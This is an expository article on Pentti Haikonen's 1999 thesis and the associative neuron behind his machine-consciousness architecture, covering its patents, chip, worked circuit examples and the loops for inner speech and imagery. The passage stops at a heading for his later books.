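# Pentti Haikonen's 1999 doctoral thesis and the origin of the associative neuron

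## What the thesis proposed and where its neuron came from

Pentti Haikonen is a Finnish engineer who works on machine consciousness, a small field that studies whether a machine could have something like a conscious mind and how to build one. In 1999 he earned a doctorate at Helsinki University of Technology with a design for such a machine. Its basic part is an artificial neuron, a circuit that combines several incoming signals into an outgoing one. Haikonen's version, the associative neuron, differs from the usual kind by keeping one incoming signal separate from the rest. He continued to use it in an experimental robot and in three later books, which appear in *Pentti O A Haikonen*, a profile on Conscious Robots, a website about the field.

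Haikonen's (1999) thesis, *An Artificial Cognitive Neural System Based on a Novel Neuron Structure*, proposed that artificial cognition should emulate human cognition. The rest of its long title mentions a modular architecture with feedback and, last, what the work implies for machine consciousness. The university's Applied Electronics Laboratory published it in Espoo as a 156-page research report. Haikonen contrasted his aim with rule-based artificial intelligence, in which a programmer specifies what the machine should do with each kind of input. For example, a medical program might list meningitis as a possible diagnosis when a patient has a fever and a stiff neck. Such a program can reach the right answer without anything resembling picturing the patient or talking the case over with oneself. Haikonen wanted his machine to duplicate inner imagery, inner speech and sensations, "perhaps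 even consciousness".

Haikonen's machine would be "a creation in its own right" that its builders could adapt to practical uses, and it did not have to model the brain. An engineer can therefore choose the materials and layout, such as using a capacitor in place of a synapse, so long as the processes match the human ones. A failure to produce anything like inner speech would refute the design, but a discovery about the wiring of the cortex would not.

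Haikonen began by reviewing how a cognitive system acquires and represents information, how its representations get their meaning, how it learns, and how it arrives at a response. From this review he listed what the machine would need: perception, attention, associative learning, pain and pleasure to reward and motivate it, and signals for match, mismatch and novelty, which mark whether an input agreed with a prediction. The machine should also have introspection, meaning that it perceives its own inner representations. The associative neuron is the basic processing unit for all of these functions. The complete system consists of modules of these neurons, and each module feeds its output back to its own perception stage. Haikonen tested both the neuron and the system in computer simulations that included visual and linguistic material.

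### The conventional neuron and how it learns

The artificial neuron in general use descends from the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943 and from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957. Haikonen, in *Associative neuron in an artificial neural network*, a patent description for the telecommunications company Nokia, explains this ancestor before he departs from it. Input signals X1 to Xn arrive at synapses, and each synapse multiplies its signal by a stored weight, W1 to Wn. A summing circuit adds the products:

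U = W1X1 + W2X2 + … + WnXn

A threshold function then turns U into the neuron's output. For example, a neuron might have three inputs with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0.5. When all three inputs are 1, U is 0.4 and the neuron stays off. If the third input drops to 0, U rises to 0.9 and the neuron switches on. Designers usually replace the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve or a piecewise linear one, so that the output can take any value within a range.

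Training a network means finding weights that make it do what the designer wants. Associative neurons are commonly trained with some version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the two signals it links are active together. In its simplest form, the change in a weight is ΔWi = ηXiY, where Xi is the input, Y is the output and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a bell rings whenever food arrives, the weight from "bell" to the neuron for "food" grows until the bell alone can activate the neuron.

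As Haikonen states the rule for a conventional neuron, the weight grows when the input is active and the output *should* be active. Early in training the bell cannot yet fire the neuron, so something else has to indicate that food is present. Because a conventional neuron has only one kind of input, this information normally comes from a training procedure outside the neuron.

A network trained by association works as an associative memory. Presenting something associated with a stored item retrieves that item, as the first bars of a song bring back the words, whereas an ordinary computer memory requires the item's address.

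What such a memory can hold depends on how its signals represent things. In a distributed signal representation, each line stands for one elementary feature, and a thing is a pattern over many lines. A cherry is round, red and small, while a beach ball is round, red and large. Twenty on/off lines can carry 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million. With a separate line for each thing, one for "cherry" and another for "beach ball", twenty lines could represent only twenty things. Distributed patterns also show what two things have in common, because shared features activate the same lines. In Conscious Robots' *Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines*, Trung Doan applies the idea to sound. A circuit behind the machine's microphone turns the spoken word "ball" into an array of, say, 1,000 signal lines, some for the harmonic frequencies in the sound and others for its pattern in time.

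### Why Haikonen wanted signals that keep their meaning

Designers build networks by placing conventional neurons side by side in layers, stacking the layers and sometimes feeding outputs back as inputs. Haikonen objects in the patent that in wide networks of this sort, the meaning of individual signals and even of groups of signals becomes unclear, and the network becomes harder to design and manage. For example, a first-layer neuron might receive lines for "red", "round" and "moving", each with its own weight. An output of 0.7 could come from a strong red and a weak round, or from the reverse. A second-layer neuron mixes several such outputs, and a few layers further on, an engineer could not label any wire without working back through all the weights.

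Attention has the same problem. To make a machine attend to colour, a designer has to strengthen activity in one place and weaken it in another, but Haikonen complains that existing networks left it unclear where, when and how to do this. The designer would need to know which lines carry colour in order to strengthen them.

His remedy is to make one input the main signal, which carries the neuron's fixed meaning, such as "red is present". The other inputs, called associative signals (the patent has "auxiliary signals"), can learn to evoke the neuron's output but cannot change what it means. Hebb's rule becomes simple to apply because the main signal indicates when the neuron should fire, and a weight grows when its associative signal and the main signal are active together. Haikonen adds that such a neuron learns quickly, perhaps from one example, though he reports no trial in the patent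 to support that figure.

In the thesis abstract, Haikonen writes that the neuron preserves the "point-of-origin meaning" of its signals. A line that starts at a detector for red means red wherever in the machine it leads. By the logic of the patent, this holds even when a memory has evoked the signal and nothing red is in view. Haikonen credits this property with making it possible to form consistent internal representations and to build larger systems from interconnected modules. Such systems depend on that consistency, because a module for words can attach the word "red" to a signal from the vision module only if the signal still means what it did when the machine learned the word. Haikonen also names syntactical order, alongside sensory information, as a source of grounding, the tie between a representation and what it is about. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain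 the same words, but their order changes who bites whom.

The thesis also calls the neuron "non-numeric", which is more puzzling because the circuit in the patent is full of quantities. A capacitor stores each weight as a voltage, a network of resistors adds voltages, and a comparator tests the total against a threshold. The label makes better sense as a description of what the signals stand for. In a conventional network, an output of 0.7 is a number that the next layer uses in its calculations, while an active signal on Haikonen's line for red means that red is present. This distinction is not absolute in the hardware, since Haikonen allows for versions in which the main signal takes continuous values. He still used the term in *The Cognitive Approach to Conscious Machines* (Haikonen, 2003), where he contrasted non-numeric processing of meaning with both artificial intelligence and classical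 neural networks.

One could object that the thesis rests on computer simulations, which consist entirely of rules and numbers. Haikonen touched on this in 2009 in *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan*, while discussing the machine's pain and pleasure functions. He wrote that no rules govern these functions, apart from some hardwired reactions, and that rules become necessary only when someone simulates the system in a program. That seems right as far as it goes, since weather happens without the equations needed to forecast it. But at least in Haikonen's patent, the neuron does not depend on this distinction, because it can be implemented either on a chip or in a program that stores the weights in memory locations.

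The complaint about blurred meaning is harder to assess. Haikonen argues for it in the patent but does not compare two networks on a task. The blurring also comes partly from a useful ability, since the inner layers of a conventional network can form features that no one thought of beforehand. A neuron with a fixed main signal needs a line whose meaning a sensor or a designer has already settled. That could be a disadvantage in a machine that only has to sort pictures into classes. The case for stable meanings is much stronger in Haikonen's machine, where one module must be able to report in its own terms what another is doing.

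### The neuron before 1999

In a 27 March post presenting the thesis, Conscious Robots (2010) credits it with introducing both the associative neuron and the cognitive architecture. However, the neuron was introduced about five years before the thesis.

Haikonen had already proposed "a novel associative artificial neuron" in *Towards associative non-algorithmic neural networks* (1994). He presented the paper at an IEEE conference on neural networks in Orlando (27 June to 2 July 1994), while he was at the Laboratory of Computer and Information Science at Helsinki University of Technology. The neuron worked with pulse trains, or sequences of short pulses. A few lines of the paper contain much of his later programme. The signals have "inherent meaning", and a designer can easily cross-connect or chain the neurons. Haikonen's examples are Pavlovian conditioning with a bell and food, and detectors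 for concepts and features. He also considered short-term and long-term memory, and noted that many of the circuits have memory without anything being added.

It is less certain whether this was already the neuron in the patent. The vocabulary changed over the five years, from "non-algorithmic" to "non-numeric" and from "inherent meaning" to "point-of-origin meaning", and the circuits in the patent operate on voltage levels. But the patented neuron shuts off its main output after a set time and can enforce a pause before the next output, so it also produces pulses. The two neurons are most likely versions of a single design.

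Nokia filed for a patent on the neuron in Finland on 26 March 1997, according to the European Patent Office's register entry for the invention, *Associative neuron in an artificial neural network* (2000). The international application was published on 1 October 1998, so the neuron's circuit diagrams were public before 1999, the year of the thesis. The Finnish patent followed on 31 May 1999 and the American one on 23 September 2003. Nokia's interest was commercial, and the uses Haikonen lists in the patent include personal electronic assistants, speech and image interpretation, robotics and "artificial creativity". He also wanted the mechanism to be simple enough to manufacture cheaply.

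A second Finnish filing, on 29 May 1997, covers a network of these neurons. The European Patent Office's *Associative neural network* (2003) lists 3 December 1998 as the date of international publication and, again, 31 May 1999 as the date of the Finnish patent. Each neuron in the network has a "concept input", which is evidently another name for the main signal. Memory elements take signals that arrive one after another and present them at the same time, as a machine would have to do with the letters of a word. A selection stage passes on the output of preferably one neuron at a time.

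By the time of the thesis, Haikonen had a neuron and a way to wire many of them into a network that could handle sequences. The thesis incorporated them into a full cognitive system with modules for different senses, inner speech and imagery, and pain and pleasure, and it included simulations of the whole system. *A modular neural system for machine cognition* (Haikonen, 2000), a conference paper he presented in Como while at Nokia Research Center, also emphasized the system. It offered a modular architecture "as a step towards thinking machines", and its abstract made no claim to a new neuron. The word "novel" in the thesis title is fair if it means that the neuron differs from the conventional one, but it doesn't mean that he invented the neuron in 1999.

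The abstract is the easiest part of the thesis to access today. Conscious Robots reprinted it in full beside a link to Part III. The complete thesis is a printed report that libraries can trace by its ISBN, 951-22-4730-5. The patent is the more convenient source for the neuron's circuits, which it describes down to the individual diodes and resistors.

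## How the associative neuron works

The neuron in the 1997 patent is a conventional neuron with an extra circuit at its output, which Haikonen calls the nucleus. The conventional part forms its weighted sum, U, from the associative signals alone. The result, V, is on when U exceeds the threshold and off otherwise. V would be the final output of a conventional neuron, but here it goes to the nucleus and serves as a prediction, based on past learning, that the feature behind the main signal S is present.

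The nucleus combines S and V with ordinary logic gates to produce four outputs:

- So = S OR V
- Yes = S AND V
- No = (NOT S) AND V
- Na = S AND (NOT V)

The main output, So, carries the neuron's fixed meaning to the rest of the network. The other three outputs indicate how the prediction compared with the input. "Na" stands for "no association", and Haikonen also calls it a "surprise indicator".

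| S | V | So | Yes | No | Na | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No input and no prediction |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Predicted but absent: mismatch |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Present but not predicted: novelty |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Predicted and present: match |

As an illustration, suppose that S means "red" and the three associative signals mean "round", "small" and "moving". After some experience with cherries, the weights are (1, 1, 0), and the threshold is 1.5. Something round, small and still comes into view, so the cue is (1, 1, 0):

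U = 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2

This is above 1.5, so V is on. If the colour detector also finds red, S is on, and the neuron turns on So and Yes. If the light is too dim for the colour detector, S is off, but V alone still turns on So, and the neuron also turns on No. This second case is recall, because the signal for red is active without any red in the input.

A cue of (1, 0, 0) would give U = 1 and evoke nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would allow recall from that single feature, but then every white plate would evoke red as well.

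Because So is the same whether the machine sees red or remembers it, other parts of the machine need the No output to tell the two cases apart. Haikonen says in the thesis abstract that the system distinguishes externally evoked representations from internally evoked ones, and the No output is one way to do this. However, No is also on when the machine expected red and did not find it. A single neuron cannot tell an unmet expectation from an ordinary memory, so that distinction has to depend on what the rest of the system is doing.

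### Controls on firing and learning

An inhibit input turns off all four outputs at once. A separate delay circuit limits the length of each So pulse by feeding a delayed copy of the pulse back to a gate on the output. The gate closes when the copy arrives and reopens when the copy ends. This gives the neuron a recovery period, during which So is off whatever the inputs are. Haikonen does not give a reason for the limit in the patent, but it would help in a system with feedback, where a signal could otherwise keep itself going indefinitely.

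Another input, C, controls learning. The synapses receive a "key signal" that is on only when both S and C are on, and a weight grows when the key signal coincides with that synapse's associative signal. With C off, the neuron can still recall what it has learned, but its weights do not change. Haikonen compares this to a person deciding, by reasoning or instinct, whether a new situation is worth learning. He also allows for a graded version in which the key signal is a small fraction of S in normal use and approaches the full strength of S during training. He does not specify what should control C.

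Because the key signal comes from the main input and not from So, remembering red does not count as another example of seeing it. If So trained the weights, a false association could strengthen itself each time it fired.

### Learning from one example or several

In the 1997 circuit, the capacitor that stores each weight charges through a resistor while the associative signal and the key signal are both on. A diode prevents the charge from flowing back. By the standard formula for a charging capacitor, the voltage after a time t, as a fraction of the supply voltage, is

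1 − e^(−t/RC)

where R is the resistance and C here is the capacitance. If the two signals overlap for three times RC, a single example brings the weight to 95% of its maximum. If they overlap for only a tenth of RC, the first example brings it to just under 10%, and it takes seven to pass half. Haikonen's statement that one example may suffice is therefore plausible for this circuit, but it depends on the components and on the threshold.

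Learning from one example is fast, but the machine can also learn features that are present only by chance. Trung Doan's account on Conscious Robots describes showing the machine balls of various sizes and colours while it hears the word "ball". If the first ball is yellow and the machine learns from that one example, it links the word to yellow as strongly as to round. After several balls, only roundness has been present every time.

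Haikonen described his next synapse in *Artificial associative neuron synapse* (Haikonen, 2004), a patent application with a Finnish filing date of 22 December 2000. Each weight can only be 0 or 1. It starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 after S and the associative signal have coincided enough times.

Haikonen designed the new circuit because the old one was hard to put on a microchip. The older circuit, as he describes it in this filing, already needed repeated coincidences. Its capacitor charged during each coincidence and slowly discharged through a second resistor, so the voltage tracked how often the two signals had recently occurred together. When the voltage passed a learning threshold, a latch set the weight to 1. But a capacitor on a microchip can realistically have a capacitance of only about 1 picofarad or less, so the discharge resistor would typically need to be 1 teraohm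 (10¹² ohms) or more. Together these values give a time constant of one second, which is long enough to span several signal pulses of, say, 100 milliseconds. Such a large resistor is hard to make on a chip, and even the small capacitor takes up a lot of space because a neuron may have 100 to 10,000 synapses.

The new circuit replaces the capacitor with a chain of four flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. Whenever the associative signal turns on, the first flip-flop records whether S is on too, and each older bit moves one place down the chain. The chain therefore holds whether S was on at each of the last four times the associative signal turned on. It needs no long time constant because the stored bits don't fade while the associative signal is off.

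Four equal resistors connect the flip-flops to a common point, and a fifth connects that point to ground. The voltage there is

V_SUM = (k/m) × supply voltage

where k is the number of flip-flops holding a 1 and m is the total number of resistors, which is five. Haikonen's text defines m as the number of resistors connected to ground, but this must be a slip. With all four flip-flops at 1, only one resistor goes to ground, so his definition would give four times the supply voltage. His own worked values use m = 5.

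In his example, S is absent for the first three pulses of the associative signal and present for the next four:

| Pulse of the associative signal | Bits in the chain, newest first | V_SUM as a fraction of supply | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 1000 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 5th | 1100 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 6th | 1110 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 7th | 1111 | 4/5 | 1 |

A comparator checks this voltage against a reference set between 3/5 and 4/5 of the supply. With a 3.3-volt supply, the last two steps are 1.98 and 2.64 volts, so a reference of 2.3 volts would work. When the voltage passes the reference, a latch sets the weight to 1, and the weight stays at 1 even if S is absent from later pulses. Lowering the reference so that three coincidences are enough makes learning faster. Haikonen also describes a version with five flip-flops and a fixed rule of four coincidences out of five.

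Haikonen notes that the main signal, S, could advance the chain in place of the associative signal. This would change what the synapse learns. Suppose S is on for the word "ball" and the associative signal is on for yellow. In the circuit as drawn, four yellow balls set the weight even if ten blue ones appear in between, because a blue ball does not advance the chain. If S advanced the chain, each blue ball would add a 0 and interrupt the run. That arrangement seems better suited to Doan's lesson, although it would ignore yellow things that are not balls.

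Because its weights are permanent, the neuron may also accumulate false associations over a long working life. If two unrelated signals coincide by chance one time in ten, a run of four coincidences will occur, on average, after about 11,000 pulses, or three hours at one pulse a second. Requiring eight in a row would extend this to about three and a half years. Haikonen allows for longer chains, and the latch has a reset input, but he does not describe when a machine should use it to unlearn something.

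Haikonen kept fast learning. *Robot brains* (Haikonen, 2007) treats "instant" and "correlative" Hebbian learning as separate methods, which correspond to learning from one coincidence and learning from a pattern of coincidences.

### Interference between stored patterns

One associative neuron can evoke only one feature. Evoking a whole pattern, such as the sound of a word, takes a neuron group, in which many associative neurons work in parallel and receive the same associative signals. In *Associative neural networks*, a chapter of *Robot brains*, Haikonen distinguishes two ways to use such a group as a memory. An autoassociative memory evokes a whole pattern from part of it, while a heteroassociative memory evokes one pattern from another that can be entirely unrelated, as when the sight of a cherry evokes its name.

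The trouble comes when stored patterns overlap. As an illustration, take one neuron for the name "cherry" and another for "beach ball", with associative signals for round, red and large. The first neuron has learned (1, 1, 0) and the second has learned (1, 1, 1). When the machine sees a cherry, the cue is (1, 1, 0):

- "cherry": 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2
- "beach ball": 1×1 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 2

With a threshold of 1.5, the neurons output both names. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would suppress both, including the correct one. Selecting the neuron with the highest sum doesn't help either, because the two sums are equal. That method does work for a beach ball, which gives sums of 2 and 3.

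In his 2009 comment on Doan's article, Haikonen blamed interference for the limited popularity of associative memories and presented his own work as a solution. He claimed that his methods allow "interference-free use of the full capacity", and that this capacity can match that of a random access memory (ordinary computer memory) of similar complexity. He referred readers to *Robot brains* for the methods and gave no test results in the comment.

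The associators in Haikonen's book include a "Hamming distance" type and an enhanced version. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. The cherry cue is at distance 0 from the pattern for "cherry" and distance 1 from the pattern for "beach ball", so a memory that selects the smallest distance gets the right name. It succeeds because it counts the missing "large" signal against "beach ball", whereas a plain weighted sum ignores signals that are off. Adding a fourth line for "small" would have a similar effect, because the cherry cue would then give a sum of 3 for "cherry" and 2 for "beach ball".

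The problem is harder when a single neuron takes part in several memories. Suppose the neuron for "red" learns from (1, 1, 0) on one occasion and from (0, 1, 1) on another, so that its weights become (1, 1, 1). It will then respond to (1, 0, 1), which it never learned, with a sum of 2, the same as for the two cues it did learn. Hamming distance can't distinguish them either, because all three cues are at distance 1 from the weights. A method that uses the full capacity without interference has to handle this case too.

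One known way to do so is to allow only one associative signal to be on at a time. Doan's example neuron group has 15,000 associative signals and 1,000 neurons, and therefore 15 million synapses. If each associative signal evokes its own pattern, the group can store 15,000 patterns of 1,000 bits each, and no two patterns share a weight. This is the same capacity as a random access memory with 15 million bits. However, the associative signals now work like addresses, and similar things no longer produce similar cues. Haikonen acknowledged this kind of trade-off when he wrote that the memory also classifies its inputs if it uses only part of its capacity.

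His claim is therefore credible for suitably chosen cues, but the calculation does not establish it for the overlapping patterns that a machine gets from its senses, which are the patterns for which an associative memory is most useful. Doan wrote more cautiously on Conscious Robots that a group with 1,000 output lines could in theory produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, but that the practical number would be far lower, partly because of interference. The two statements are compatible because Doan was counting the patterns that the output lines could display, not the number that the synapses could store.

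The method of selecting outputs also affects capacity. For a related type of binary memory, Hobson and Austin designed a threshold function that makes fuller use of the known structure of the output patterns. It increased the memory's capacity in their simulations. This supports the general idea that better selection reduces interference, but they did not test Haikonen's circuits.

### The 2006 chip

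Nokia Research Center built a neuron group in hardware. The conference paper *An associative neuron group microchip* (2002) dealt with the idea, and *An Associative Neuron Group Microchip with analog EEPROM weight matrix* (2006) describes a working chip with 8 associative neurons and 128 synapses, or 16 per neuron if they are divided evenly. The chip was meant for "human-like cognitive systems" that process information through links between distributed signal patterns.

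The 2006 chip stores its weights in EEPROM, memory that keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten electrically. Haikonen had suggested this technology in the 1997 patent, noting that manufacturers already used it in chips for storing speech. Each cell holds a continuous value, so the weights, as in the first patent, are not limited to 0 and 1. The designers used a standard CMOS chip-making process whose smallest features measure 0.35 micrometres. *Implementation experiments of analog nonvolatile memory with a standard 0.35 μm CMOS* (2004) had shown that this was feasible, reporting reliable cells of "medium accuracy" made in two such processes without any change to the manufacturing.

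In measurements on the 2006 chip, the neuron group associated signal patterns with each other as intended, and the memory cells worked accurately and reliably. This is good evidence that the basic mechanism works outside a computer simulation. The published abstract gives no figures for interference or for the number of patterns the group could hold, so the chip does not settle Haikonen's later claim about full capacity. The chip was also very small compared with a practical network. Haikonen had estimated in the 1997 patent that such a network usually needs 10,000 to a million neurons, and even 10,000 would take 1,250 of these chips.

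## How modules built from these neurons produce inner speech and imagery

A neuron group can evoke one pattern from another only if the whole cue is available at once. Spoken words arrive one sound at a time, so by the end of "tap" the signal for "t" is gone. The memory elements in Nokia's May 1997 patent therefore hold the earlier signals until the last one arrives.

As an illustration, let letters stand for sounds. Three letters in three possible positions give nine associative signals, such as "t first" and "p third". The neuron for "tap" has learned t first, a second and p third, while the neuron for "pat" has learned p first, a second and t third. When the machine receives t, a and p in that order, the sums are:

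- "tap": 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- "pat": 0 + 1 + 0 = 1

If the lines recorded only which letters had occurred, both sums would be 3.

The selection stage then passes on only "tap". The patent's abstract, in the European Patent Office record, leaves the selection criterion open but recommends choosing "at most one neuron at a time", so the network can also output nothing. If the machine hears the unfamiliar word "tip", the neuron for "tap" gets a sum of 2. If the criterion is the highest sum above 2.5, no neuron is selected, and the machine can treat the word as unknown instead of mishearing it as "tap". Selecting a single neuron matters more for words than for visual features, because the lines for red and round can both be on for the same object, while a mixture of "tap" and "pat" is not a word.

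### One perception/response loop

Haikonen's thesis abstract describes a system of "perception/response loop modules" linked to each other by association. He draws the circuit of a single loop in "You Only Live Twice", a 2005 paper in the British AISB symposium proceedings *Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness*. The paper cites the thesis as a source for these loops, so the basic design probably dates from 1999, though the details may have changed.

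For one feature, such as red, the loop works as follows:

1. The colour detector sends its signal to a "feedback neuron" at the perception stage.
2. The feedback neuron turns on a percept, the signal that the rest of the machine treats as something perceived. The module broadcasts the percept to the other modules and also passes it to its own associative neuron for red.
3. This associative neuron receives the other modules' broadcasts as associative signals. If it has learned them, they can turn it on even when the detector finds no red.
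4. The associative neuron's output returns to the feedback neuron, which turns on the same percept for red.

The fourth step is reentry. A real module would run a very large number of these loops side by side, one for each feature.

When only the feedback signal is on, Haikonen counts the percept as imagination. When the sensory signal is also on, the feedback "primes" it, making it stronger and more likely to pass the thresholds elsewhere in the system. For example, a signal of strength 0.4 for dim red would fail a threshold of 0.6, but 0.3 of priming would raise it above the threshold.

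At a strength of 0.3, the feedback helps the machine see a dim red that it expects, but is too weak to produce an imagined red by itself. At 0.6 it can produce one, but the machine will also perceive red wherever it wrongly expects it. Haikonen does not say in the paper how the machine should set this strength.

### Why imagination uses the perception circuits

Haikonen uses the same modules for perception and imagination mainly because imagined things need to have meanings tied to the real world. If a separate imagination module had its own signal for red, the machine would have to learn that this signal and the one from the colour detector meant the same thing. Using a single line for both perceived and imagined red avoids this. Reuse also saves circuitry, since a separate module would need a second copy of the elementary features, which form a kind of alphabet.

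The features also let the machine imagine things it has not seen. As Trung Doan explains on Conscious Robots, a machine that has seen only a yellow ball can imagine a ball of another colour by turning off the line for yellow and turning on a different one. A machine with a single signal for "yellow ball" could recall the ball but could not change its colour.

Haikonen cites brain research by Le Bihan, Kosslyn and others as evidence that visual imagination uses the same brain areas as vision. This makes the design more plausible as a way to emulate human thought. But the machine does not have to copy the brain, so the arguments from meaning and economy matter more.

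Haikonen notes that a person reaching for a familiar object with closed eyes can open the hand by the right amount without clearly imagining the object. Circulating every visual feature would be wasteful in this case, so in the 2005 paper he adds "token" signals, which can be a small subset of the sensory signals. The machine associates the tokens with both the object's full set of features and the finger positions for grasping it, so a vague image can start a precise movement.

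Inner speech raises the question of why a speaker who is also the listener would need to say anything. Haikonen answers that no inner speaker knows the thought beforehand. Previous thoughts, sensory percepts and bodily needs evoke several subconscious candidate thoughts in parallel. The most intense candidate wins, and the machine becomes aware of it only when it returns to the perception stage as something like heard speech. In *Consciousness and the Quest for Sentient Robots* (2013), Haikonen calls these returned signals "virtual percepts" and notes that the brain has no sensors for observing its own neurons, so on his view we have to hear our thoughts to know what they are.

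### From a word to an image

Suppose the machine has a visual module and a hearing module, and each receives the other's broadcasts. During a lesson, it sees a yellow ball while it hears "ball". The visual module turns on its lines for round and yellow. The hearing module turns on the pattern for the word, which in Doan's illustration is 270 of its 1,000 lines. The visual neuron for "round" has its main signal on while the word pattern arrives on its associative inputs, so it learns the connection.

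Later, the machine hears "ball" with no ball in view:

1. The hearing module broadcasts the word pattern.
2. The visual neuron for "round" has no main signal, but the word pattern takes its weighted sum above the threshold and it turns on.
3. Its output returns to the visual perception stage, where the feedback neuron turns on the percept for "round".
4. The visual module broadcasts this percept as it would any other, and the percept can evoke further associations, such as a memory of a ball rolling.

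This is an image only in a limited sense, because the machine reactivates some of the signal lines that were on when it saw a ball but does not draw a circle. If the lessons included enough colours, the imagined ball may have no colour. Haikonen seems content with this, since in a similar example about a tomato he asks only for "at least a vague mental representation".

Doan works through the same association in the other direction. Seeing a ball evokes the word pattern, which can go to a speech circuit and be spoken through a loudspeaker. If the pattern goes instead to the hearing module's perception stage, the machine hears the word as inner speech. The two directions need separate synapses, but one lesson can train both sets. With Doan's figures, connecting 10,000 visual lines to 1,000 word neurons takes 10 million synapses, and connecting the 1,000 word lines to 10,000 visual neurons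 takes another 10 million.

The example also shows how signals can keep their original meaning and still serve as language. Each line in the word pattern still represents a feature of the sound, but the whole pattern comes to stand for a ball. In his 2009 comment, Haikonen called this symbolic use of signal groups a prerequisite for natural language and inner speech.

This example broadly agrees with the thesis abstract, in which Haikonen describes cross-connected modules, inner words and imagery, and their return to perception. The path through the circuit comes from the 2005 paper. The numbers are Doan's. Doan owned a copy of the thesis, but Haikonen says that Doan worked out his examples from the principles in *Robot brains*.

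### Attention, pain and pleasure

Because the modules are cross-connected, a yellow ball can evoke a word, a blue ball, a slope and an old injury, and each of these can evoke more. Doan remarks that a machine would probably "day-dream all day" if it did not select among these associations.

Attention is one means of selection, and in the 2005 design it works by priming. Haikonen's example is the question "What is the color of a tomato?" The word "tomato" evokes "small", "round" and "red" in separate groups of loops for size, shape and colour. The word "color" primes only the colour loops, so the module broadcasts "red", the answer, more strongly than the other two signals. This partly answers his complaint in the first patent that designers of neural networks did not know where to apply attention, because in this design the location of the colour lines is known.

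The machine needs short-term memory to keep the tomato's features active while it answers. In the simplest arrangement that Doan describes, each output line of a neuron group feeds back to its own input, and the pattern circulates until a control signal stops it. Holding one pattern this way occupies an entire group and keeps its circuits running, so long-term memories are stored in the synapses instead. Ingenia's *Reverse Engineering the Mind* likewise describes Haikonen's architecture at Nokia as relying heavily on networks with feedback to store and retrieve states.

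Short-term memory also lets the machine abandon a failed line of thought and return to its starting point, but the candidate that won the first time would probably win again. Haikonen recognizes this and asks for a mechanism to suppress candidates that the machine has already tried, but he does not design one in the paper.

The match, mismatch and novelty signals direct attention to whatever has changed. In Doan's example, the machine compares the ball it sees with a signal pattern from a split second earlier. While the ball stays still, the two agree and the neuron group signals a match. When the ball starts to roll away, the group signals a mismatch, which attracts attention. A square box unlike anything the machine has seen evokes no prediction, so the group signals novelty. In the 2005 paper, Haikonen extends the idea to thinking, where a mismatch between a thought and a goal primes the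 search for another thought.

Pain and pleasure affect the whole system. In Haikonen's 2009 account, damage detectors trigger the pain reaction, which works through thresholds to interrupt whatever the machine is doing. Another activity can then take over, and if it happens to stop the damage, the pain ends. Pleasure also works through thresholds, but it sustains the current activity. Haikonen wrote this partly to correct Doan, who had given the machine explicit rules such as "Pain is Bad" and "Avoid Bad things". Haikonen's machine must instead learn which activities lead to pain.

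The pain reaction is a simple mechanism that makes the machine stop what it is doing, but at first it doesn't indicate what to do instead. If only one of ten activities would help and the machine chose among them at random, it would need ten attempts on average to find the right one. Its few hardwired reactions would have to protect it in the meantime.

Experience helps because the machine stores values of good and bad along with its percepts. According to Haikonen, people originally get these values from taste and smell, and a robot without those senses could have artificial "good" and "bad" inputs for reward and punishment. When the machine imagines an event, it also recalls the event's stored value. Haikonen gives the example of choosing between the cinema and television, a choice that would be random without such values. The film is good and the television is dull, but it is raining and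 he is tired.

### The features associated with consciousness

Haikonen lists in the thesis abstract several features of the system that people commonly attribute to consciousness. The later descriptions make it possible to match each of them to a part of the wiring:

| Feature | Wiring that supplies it | Description of the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor lines to the feedback neurons, and the associations that their percepts evoke | AISB paper |
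| Inner imagery | Feedback signals that turn on visual percepts without sensory input | AISB paper |
| Inner speech | The same kind of feedback in the hearing module | Doan's account |
| Introspection | The return of internally produced signals to the perception stage | AISB paper |
| Telling external from internal origin | Presence or absence of the sensory signal, which the neuron's No output can help to indicate | AISB paper and the first 1997 patent |
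| Cross-module reportability | Broadcasts from each module to the associative inputs of the others | AISB paper |
| Attention | Priming and thresholds | AISB paper |
| Short-term memory | Output lines that feed back to their own inputs | Doan's account |

Inner imagery, inner speech and introspection all depend on reentry, so removing the return path would remove all three. Introspection here has the narrow meaning that the machine perceives an evoked image of a ball by the same route as a ball in front of it. The loop alone does not give the machine the thought that it is imagining something.

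The machine can best distinguish external from internal origin at the moment of perception, when it can check whether a sensory signal is present. But Haikonen concedes in the 2005 paper that it may not be able to distinguish a memory of a real event from a memory of an imagined one. He suggests storing some kind of "true and false, make-believe value" with each memory, but does not provide a circuit for it.

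In the thesis abstract, cross-module reportability means that one or all of the other modules can report a module's activity "in their own terms". For example, when the visual module broadcasts "red", the hearing module can respond with the word. Such a report is only as reliable as the association behind it. If the machine had learned the word "green" for red things, it would report the wrong colour.

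### The simulations

Haikonen writes in the thesis abstract that his simulations verified the operation of the neuron and the cognitive system, but he does not specify the images, words, tasks or scores. The abstract of his 2000 conference paper contains no results either.

"Verified" could therefore mean anything from one word evoking one picture to a long chain of inner speech about a changing scene. The abstracts do not establish how many words the system could learn before they began to interfere, whether its trains of thought stayed on a subject, or whether reentry improved performance. A good test of reentry would be to give the same tasks to a copy of the system with the return paths cut. Without those paths, the cross-connections could still evoke the word for a ball, so success at naming things would be evidence for the associative neurons but not for reentry.

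Later researchers tried Haikonen's associative networks on practical problems. *Associative neural networks for machine consciousness* reports improvements in all the technologies examined, including speech recognition, emotion recognition in speech, and silent speech recognition from the electrical activity of muscles. These results support the view that associative processing is useful, but they come from separate applications and don't test the complete 1999 system.

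## What the later books and robot kept, and the case for consciousness

Haikonen kept the associative neuron and the perception/response loop in all his later work. He added emotions, motor control and a robot, and he changed his mind more than once about what would make the machine conscious.

### The books

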